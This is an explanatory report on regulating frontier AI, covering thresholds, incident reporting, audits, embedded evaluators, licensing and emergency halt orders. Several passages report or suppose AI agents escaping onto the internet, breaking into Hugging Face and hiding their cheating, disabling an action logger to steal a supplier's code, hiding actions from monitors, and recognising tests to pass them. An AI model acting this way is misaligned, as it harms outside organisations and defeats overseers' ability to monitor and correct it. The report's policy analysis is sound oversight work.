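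On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for capability thresholds. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show they could still monitor their models.

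Pachocki warns that comparing laboratories is difficult because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well. One divides the text into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, while the other divides it into 200 tokens and has 1.00. The second model looks worse, although the total prediction error is 200 nats for both. Dividing that total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score of 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per byte.

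Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, with the text divided into tokens the same way. But Microsoft could do this only because OpenAI gave it access to the text. A regulator would probably need its own secret test text, since developers could train on a public one.

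A more serious problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model gains after pretraining. thezvi notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable because it could reason. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all of that progress. If perplexity became the only legal limit, developers would also have a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which is how the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in learned to share notes.

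Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which perplexity value. Perplexity could be a useful warning that a model is likely to have new abilities, but regulators would still have to test the model to find out what they are.

### When the rules should apply

A law can require checks before training, before internal deployment or before release. The choice depends partly on when a developer can measure what the threshold uses. Before training, a developer knows how much compute and money it plans to use. It can measure perplexity during pretraining, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model to test.

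The accidents of 2026 all fell outside the reach of a release-only law, but earlier checks might have prevented some of them:

| Accident | Check before training | Check before internal use | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get onto the internet during training, May | Could require isolation and monitoring | Too late | Too late |
| Hugging Face break-in during a test, July | Could require monitoring, which might have revealed the habit early | Could prevent it, if testing counts as use | Never happens for the main model, which OpenAI did not plan to release |
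| Medicare portal, during an internal research task, June | Could require monitoring | Could require the safeguards that customers' versions have | Does not cover OpenAI's own use |

A rule that applies only when a model is released would also miss a model that put a hidden flaw into its successor's code, or one that thieves copied from the developer's servers. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once the model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy.

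The definition of internal use matters as much as the stage. If a law covered only employees' everyday work with a model, it would not cover a hacking test. Legislators could avoid this by covering any activity in which a model can run code or use tools.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to assess risks every time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Some years ago, OpenAI similarly suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that independent review before training might become important at some point.

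Earlier checks have drawbacks. Developers train many experimental models, and a full review of each would overwhelm any agency. There is no model to examine before training, so a review at that stage can cover only the plans, such as whether the computers are isolated and who will watch the agents. A sensible rule would require a short notice and basic security before a large training run, tests of dangerous abilities before internal use, and broader tests before release.

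### Correcting a threshold

A regulator can check whether a compute threshold has become too high by running the same tests of dangerous abilities on new models every few months. It would record the smallest amount of training compute among the models that show these abilities. If that amount falls from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, a threshold of 10^26 is about three times too high. An accident involving a model outside the rules would also be a sign that the threshold is too high. So would several developers reporting 9.9 × 10^25 operations, which would suggest that they were designing their training to stay under the threshold. If most of the models above the threshold are well behind the frontier and don't show the dangerous abilities, it is too low.

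Someone also needs the power to update the threshold. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. In California, a state department reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. If an amendment took two years, the compute needed for a given capability could fall at least ninefold in that time.

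An agency that can change a threshold quickly can loosen rules as well as tighten them. In early 2025, a Commission working paper suggested 10^22 operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines, published that July, used 10^23, a tenfold increase that made the rules narrower.

Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent evaluation body define the tiers, because developers can classify their own models quickly but without verification, and thresholds set in law have authority but are slow to change. Such a body would need enough experts to keep up with the companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that government has them. A legislature could reduce the burden by making the threshold fall automatically, for instance by a factor of three each year, unless the agency published evidence for a different number. The agency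 would then have to justify keeping the threshold unchanged, and delays or staff shortages would no longer weaken the rules by default.

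## Seeing what developers do: reporting, audits and embedded evaluators

Regulators can't halt a test or fine a company for hiding an accident if they don't know about it. The Institute for Law & AI describes "a major knowledge gap" between AI companies and governments. It argues that mandatory incident reports help most when a technology changes quickly, because real incidents can settle disagreements about its risks.

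California has found it hard to get information after an incident. In September 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases.

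OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account through discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. A settlement could end the case before then. Requiring developers to report in advance would save regulators much of this effort.

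### Safety plans and incident reports

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a transparency report for each model they release. It sets no standard for either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak plan, but it breaks the law if it ignores that plan.

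In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Developers also send confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

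The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and a break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside it. It covers harm from a catastrophe, as well as a loss of control or a theft of model weights if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

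Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether it did. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI when they hid their cheating, and that a hacking test is not a test designed to provoke deception. It would still be hard to prove how much any such deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

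OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. This requirement would probably help more than a shorter deadline, because the deadline starts only at discovery.

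New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Tam.

The EU's AI Act classes some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk," including those above its compute threshold. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

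The EU's penalties are much larger than those of the US states. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California is about the list price of 43 days of agent use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of use.

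Bonta's lawsuit shows that older laws can apply to cases that a reporting law doesn't cover. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit is based on unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The suit also asks the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from unlawful practices, which could cost far more. No court had ruled on the claims when Bonta filed them.

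### Audits and a registry of auditors

An incident report contains only what the developer knows and decides to include. An auditor can look for what the developer missed or left out. The Illinois law was the first in the United States to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). But its audits check compliance, so an auditor might confirm that a company had followed its plan without assessing whether the plan was good.

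In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that created what AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* calls the first state framework for independent AI auditing. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers, much like the system Ball proposes. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. Its original version had auditors enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. A registry could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor or give auditors access to anything.

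AI Central objects that audits and embedded evaluators do not address the engineering failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that large laboratories can afford such rules more easily than their smaller competitors. A well-set threshold would spare small developers the cost. The first objection depends on what auditors have to check, which could include the isolation of test environments.

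### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer covered by all these laws is using an unreleased model to maintain its code. One of the model's agents switches off the program that records its actions, then hides the change. It uses a stolen password to enter a supplier's server and copies some source code. Nobody is injured, and staff discover the incident on 11 March.

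| Source of information | What would have to be true | When someone outside would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Nothing, because it describes plans and not incidents | Never |
| SB 53 incident report | Hiding the change counts as deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | By 26 March |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risk | The developer mentions the incident in its assessment | Within about three months |
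| RAISE Act report | The incident meets New York's definition | By 14 March |
| Illinois SB 315 | The incident meets the state's definition, or an auditor finds it | After an incident report, or in 2028 through an audit |
| EU report | The developer follows the code, and the Act covers the unreleased model | By 16 March |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator can read the logs or talk to the staff involved | The evaluator on 11 March or earlier, a regulator only if the terms allow it |
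| Employee | Someone decides to tell the attorney general | As early as 11 March |

If the agent had left the recording program alone, the supplier would have lost the same code, but the developer would probably have had nothing to report to California. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the supplier, which was the main failure in the Medicare case. Legislators could fix both problems by adding unauthorised access to another organisation's systems to the list of reportable incidents and requiring developers to notify the victim.

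It is also unclear, for a different reason, whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights in the EU. A model that maintains the code behind a popular chatbot might or might not meet those conditions.

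### Evaluators who work inside the company

Large banks have government examiners working on their premises all year. The examiners can read internal records, question staff and follow a problem from one department to another, instead of relying on documents the bank prepares for them. The bank cannot refuse them entry, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

Resident examiners can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

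Amodei proposed a version of this system for AI in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators permanent access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. METR has said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. With that access, an evaluator investigating why an agent broke into another company could examine the training code, read the agent's transcripts and talk to the staff who had seen the warnings.

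Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October Anthropic also brought in six METR researchers, on terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic had removed and whether it agrees with the removals. Other evaluators have less access, and some that do narrow reviews, such as the biosafety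 nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. They began with a three-week pilot, which The Straits Times describes in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) give the terms.

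| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and tools like those of the risk teams | Anthropic can have some kinds of information removed |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, with internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the public received only a summary that OpenAI could redact |
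| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and the company's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
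| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models, for research on what happens inside them during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious of the November group. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

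The complaint that this falls short of Altman's promise is justified. Zvi points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that no agreement covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be central to a bank examiner's job. OpenAI answers that each evaluator receives the access its work needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an evaluator can't always know at the start what it will need. Someone studying the Hugging Face incident from test transcripts alone might never have learned that in June the staff advised letting the test continue.

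Limited access can still be useful. In the pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators did not verify this. The companies also reasonably worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, especially if the same nonprofit works inside several companies.

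Voluntary access also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body it had worked with before, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also note that bank supervision began as an agreement among banks and only later became law, so today's weak arrangements could be a start. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei lists embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in a federal law. Such a law would have to give evaluators a right of entry and require them to tell the regulator about serious dangers. Lawmakers would have to decide separately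 whether the regulator could then block a model.

### Signs that oversight is failing

Developers may write their safety documents mainly to satisfy the law. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document to the state and use another itself. A more innocent explanation is that lawyers promise less in a document that carries penalties. A regulator could compare the two documents and ask about every precaution that appears only in the internal one. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If the number stays at zero for a year, the reviews are probably a formality.

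Auditors, like Ball's private bodies, have a reason to please the clients who pay them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and let it use their models, and they could withdraw both. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its report.

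Bank supervision suggests a way to keep auditors independent of the AI developers who fund them. Some US bank examiners work for an agency funded by fees from the banks it supervises, but a bank can't choose its examiners or withhold the fee after a bad report. A regulator could likewise charge AI developers a levy and assign the auditors itself. As long as developers hire their own auditors, signs that an audit may not be independent include the company replacing its auditor soon after a critical report and the auditor earning more from other work for the company than from the audit.

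Auditors may also be too few for the amount of material. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If N transcripts contain k serious incidents and an auditor reads n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one incident is approximately

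1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed included six break-ins. Six evaluators, each reading one transcript every ten minutes for eight hours a day, would read 288 a day, or about 3,000 in two working weeks. That would give them a 12% chance of finding a break-in. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 55,000, which would take more than nine months of working days.

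Evaluators can do better by searching for suspicious transcripts instead of choosing them at random, and by using AI to read them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on AI agents for this, but Mother Jones reports that they found the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. Auditors should therefore publish how much material people read, how much AI read, and how often the two disagreed on a sample that both had read. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. If building time shrinks while checking time stays the same, the checkers are falling behind or skipping work.

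Secrecy is the hardest problem for outsiders to judge, because some of it is justified. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that information reaching rivals can make a race more dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this risk by exempting incident reports from California's public records law.

But companies can also use trade secrets to resist disclosure altogether. xAI sued California over another law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Even a few permitted kinds of redaction can remove a lot, as they did from METR's assessment of Anthropic's AI research. The regulator should receive the full version in confidence so it can judge whether each redaction protects a real secret.

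### Employees who report dangers

Employees may know about a danger months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers cannot retaliate against them for reporting a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Connecticut has passed a narrower law than the other states. Tam describes it as focusing on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

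These protections may not cover conversations with outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak wrote that he was fired over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job." OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

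SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not disclosures to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. Korbak says he had also raised concerns inside OpenAI for months, and SB 53 might protect those warnings if they met its standard of danger. An employee who told only METR would have a weaker claim to protection, even if METR's staff worked inside the company.

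The three researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If they are right, giving evaluators more formal access will achieve little, because staff will be afraid to tell them where to look. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the people employees may safely tell, and require those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

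## Requiring permission to train, use or release a model

Under licensing, a developer may not train, use or release a covered model until an authority agrees. Without it, a regulator that learns of a danger from an audit has to persuade the developer to stop, or take it to court. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show that its model is acceptably safe instead of the regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

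### From the 2023 proposals to Amodei's

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable models. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to train them, as one way to enforce safety standards. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

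Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers of the largest models would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights for testing if it asked. They could not release a model without taking part in the testing, but the bill did not require good test results.

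Amodei came to support a permission requirement later. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have added paperwork and missed the real risks, because nobody yet knew what form these would take. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

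In November he extended the proposal to cover training and use before release. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could also block either one if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This is a large change because a rule covering only release would not have applied to the break-ins of 2026.

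### Approval on the model of medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using well-controlled trials, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA aims to decide within about ten months of accepting an ordinary application, or six months for a priority one. If the agency misses its target, the drug stays off the market. If the FDA rejects the application, the company can supply more evidence, ask for a hearing and finally go to a federal appeals court.

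The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but the company can begin human trials 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency objects. An AI law could copy both rules. A developer would give the regulator 30 days' notice before a large training run or before using a new model internally, and could proceed unless the regulator objected. It would need explicit approval to release the model.

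The main difficulty with requiring permission is how long a review takes. If capability doubles every four months, the newest models at the end of a ten-month review are 5.7 times as capable as those at the start. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory process, a delay no AI developer could work with.

Evidence that a model is safe is also harder to produce than evidence that a drug is safe. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with those who did not, and a side effect that affects one patient in 100 will show up. Nobody can run a trial that exposes half the participants to a loss of control, and the behaviour testers are looking for may occur only once in tens of thousands of runs.

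### Certification on the model of aircraft

An aircraft maker first agrees with the FAA on which safety standards apply to a new design and how the maker will prove that the design meets them. If no existing standard covers a feature of the aircraft, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The maker then does the tests and analyses, and the FAA certifies the design. After that, airlines report faults, and the agency can order repairs or ground the fleet.

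The FAA has no fixed deadline, but a maker's application for an airliner expires after five years, and newer standards may then apply. A maker can challenge a final FAA decision in a federal appeals court.

For AI, the proof would probably be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a developer wants to run coding agents internally and claims that they will not break into outside systems. Its evidence is that agents try to break out in one run in 10,000, the isolation of their computers fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitoring software misses one escape in 20. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected escape in 20 million runs, so a company with a million runs a day should expect one every 20 days.

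A good examiner would ask whether the three failures are independent. An agent skilled enough to get through the isolation may also know how to hide from the monitor. If the monitor misses every agent that escapes, the rate rises to one a day. Aviation engineers face the same problem, but they have learned from decades of crash investigations which parts fail together. They usually aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. No one could currently show that an AI system's failure rate is anywhere near that low.

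The FAA also shows how certification can weaken. It lacks the staff to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking. Boeing staff did part of this work on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the plane in 2019.

### Testing by licensed private bodies

Amodei's June essay leaves open whether an agency or government-authorised private organisations should do the testing. The most detailed American proposal for private testing is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations," and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one.

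A verifier could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and would cover internal use as well as release. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would address any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

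This scheme supervises developers rather than licensing models, because a developer must register before it trains or operates a frontier model but doesn't need anyone to approve the model itself. If the developer rejects a verifier's advice, the only consequence is that the verifier can record its disagreement, unless the risk is imminent or the Under Secretary's later regulations make the fix compulsory. Legislators could turn this into a permission system by adding one sentence that forbids release until the verifier has given a favourable opinion.

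Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $100 billion to society could pass this test despite a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $50 billion. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patients who take a drug's risks usually get its benefits, whereas an AI accident could harm people who gained nothing from the model.

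| | Drug-style approval | Aviation-style certification | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Prove that benefits outweigh risks before release | Prove that the design meets agreed standards | Hire a verifier, give it access and answer its reports |
| Evidence | Controlled trials, or for AI the nearest substitute | A safety case with tests and analysis | The verifier's own assessment of plans, monitoring and safeguards |
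| Time limit | A target of about 6 or 10 months | None for the agency | A report at least every 6 months |
| If the reviewer is late | The product stays off the market | The product stays on the ground | The developer carries on |
| Appeal | More evidence, a hearing, then an appeals court | An appeals court | A written reply to the verifier, with court review only of government orders |

Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends the private approach on the grounds that specialists already have the expertise and would compete to do the work well. The Commerce Department would set the criteria and step in only for emergencies. Competition has the same weakness here as in Ball's similar proposal, because developers choose and pay their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act partly corrects for this by taking away a verifier's licence if models it approved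 turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk only its business.

### When the reviewer is late

The rule for what happens when an agency misses its review deadline can matter more than the standard of proof. Suppose an agency can review 20 models a year and 30 apply. If a missed deadline counts as approval, ten models a year are released without review, and developers have a reason to swamp the agency with applications. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the queue grows by ten a year, and after one year a new applicant waits an extra six months for a review.

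As a compromise, the rules could let the agency extend a deadline once, with written reasons, and then allow a limited release to a few hundred monitored customers until it decides. This would keep pressure on both the agency and the developer. It would not suit a developer that wants to publish its model's weights, because no one can limit or reverse such a release.

The FRONTIER Act's verification requirement could also take effect late. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing regulations would be due in late August. If the first licence followed on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until that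 July. With a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon would grow about 45-fold between the bill's passage and the hiring deadline.

### How much an imperfect test helps

Every permission system depends on tests that make mistakes in both directions. Let q be the share of models that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly blocks. The share of approved models that are dangerous is then

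s = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

and the chance of at least one dangerous model among n approvals is

1 − (1 − s)^n

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval, 5 of which are dangerous, and the test blocks 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it approves 1 dangerous model and 85.5 safe ones, so about 1.2% of approved models are dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked | Share of approved models that are dangerous | Chance of at least one in ten approvals |
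|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5% | 40% |
| Catches 80% | 1 | 9.5 | 1.2% | 11% |
| Catches 40% | 3 | 9.5 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Two independent tests that each catch 80% | 0.2 | 18 | 0.3% | 3% |

Detection could fall from 80% to 40% if some dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. Most of the benefit would disappear, and nobody would notice from the results, because the agency would only see more models pass. A second test helps a lot if it fails for different reasons, for instance because it examines a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. If a model can recognise both tests, the second does little except block more safe models.

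Allowing retakes would also undermine the system. If a developer could resubmit an unchanged model and the test's errors were random, a dangerous model would pass within three attempts about half the time. An agency would have to require a real change to the model before each new attempt and count earlier failures as evidence against it.

Of the 13.5 models that the better test blocks, 9.5 are safe. Developers who complained about a refusal would therefore usually be right, which would put the agency under constant pressure to relax its standards. The test is still worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, that threshold would rise to about 12 times. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about how large this harm ratio is and what share of models are dangerous, and no one has measured either.

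Sceptics cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI held back the full version of the model in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director, for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive. The mistake did little harm, since OpenAI released the full version nine months later. A delay that long would harm a developer far more in 2026, but failing to catch a model that can break into other companies would also do more harm.

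thezvi's objection to Amodei's plan is that the large laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, so a requirement to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The calculation supports this. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models prevents nothing if the developer may release them anyway.

### Orders to halt a model

A permission system needs a way to stop a model that proves dangerous after approval. Without such a system, an emergency order is the government's only control. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious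 act (such as a cyberattack) carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 June that a model meets this test. It has until 4 June to tell the Secretary, who serves a provisional order on 5 June that takes effect at once. Normally the developer first gets a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The developer has until 15 June to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision could come on 15 July.

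The provisional order expires on 20 July, 45 days after it began. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, which leaves five days if both sides use all their time. Once the provisional order has lapsed, the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings. The developer can ask a federal court in Washington to overturn the order only once it is final, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

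The high threshold would exclude most accidents so far. The bill does not require any damage to have happened, but the Secretary would have found it hard to argue that the Hugging Face agents were about to cause $1 billion of it. An order could stop a model that had begun to attack hospitals, but it would probably not have stopped a test in which agents had only found a way onto the internet and were still easy to stop.

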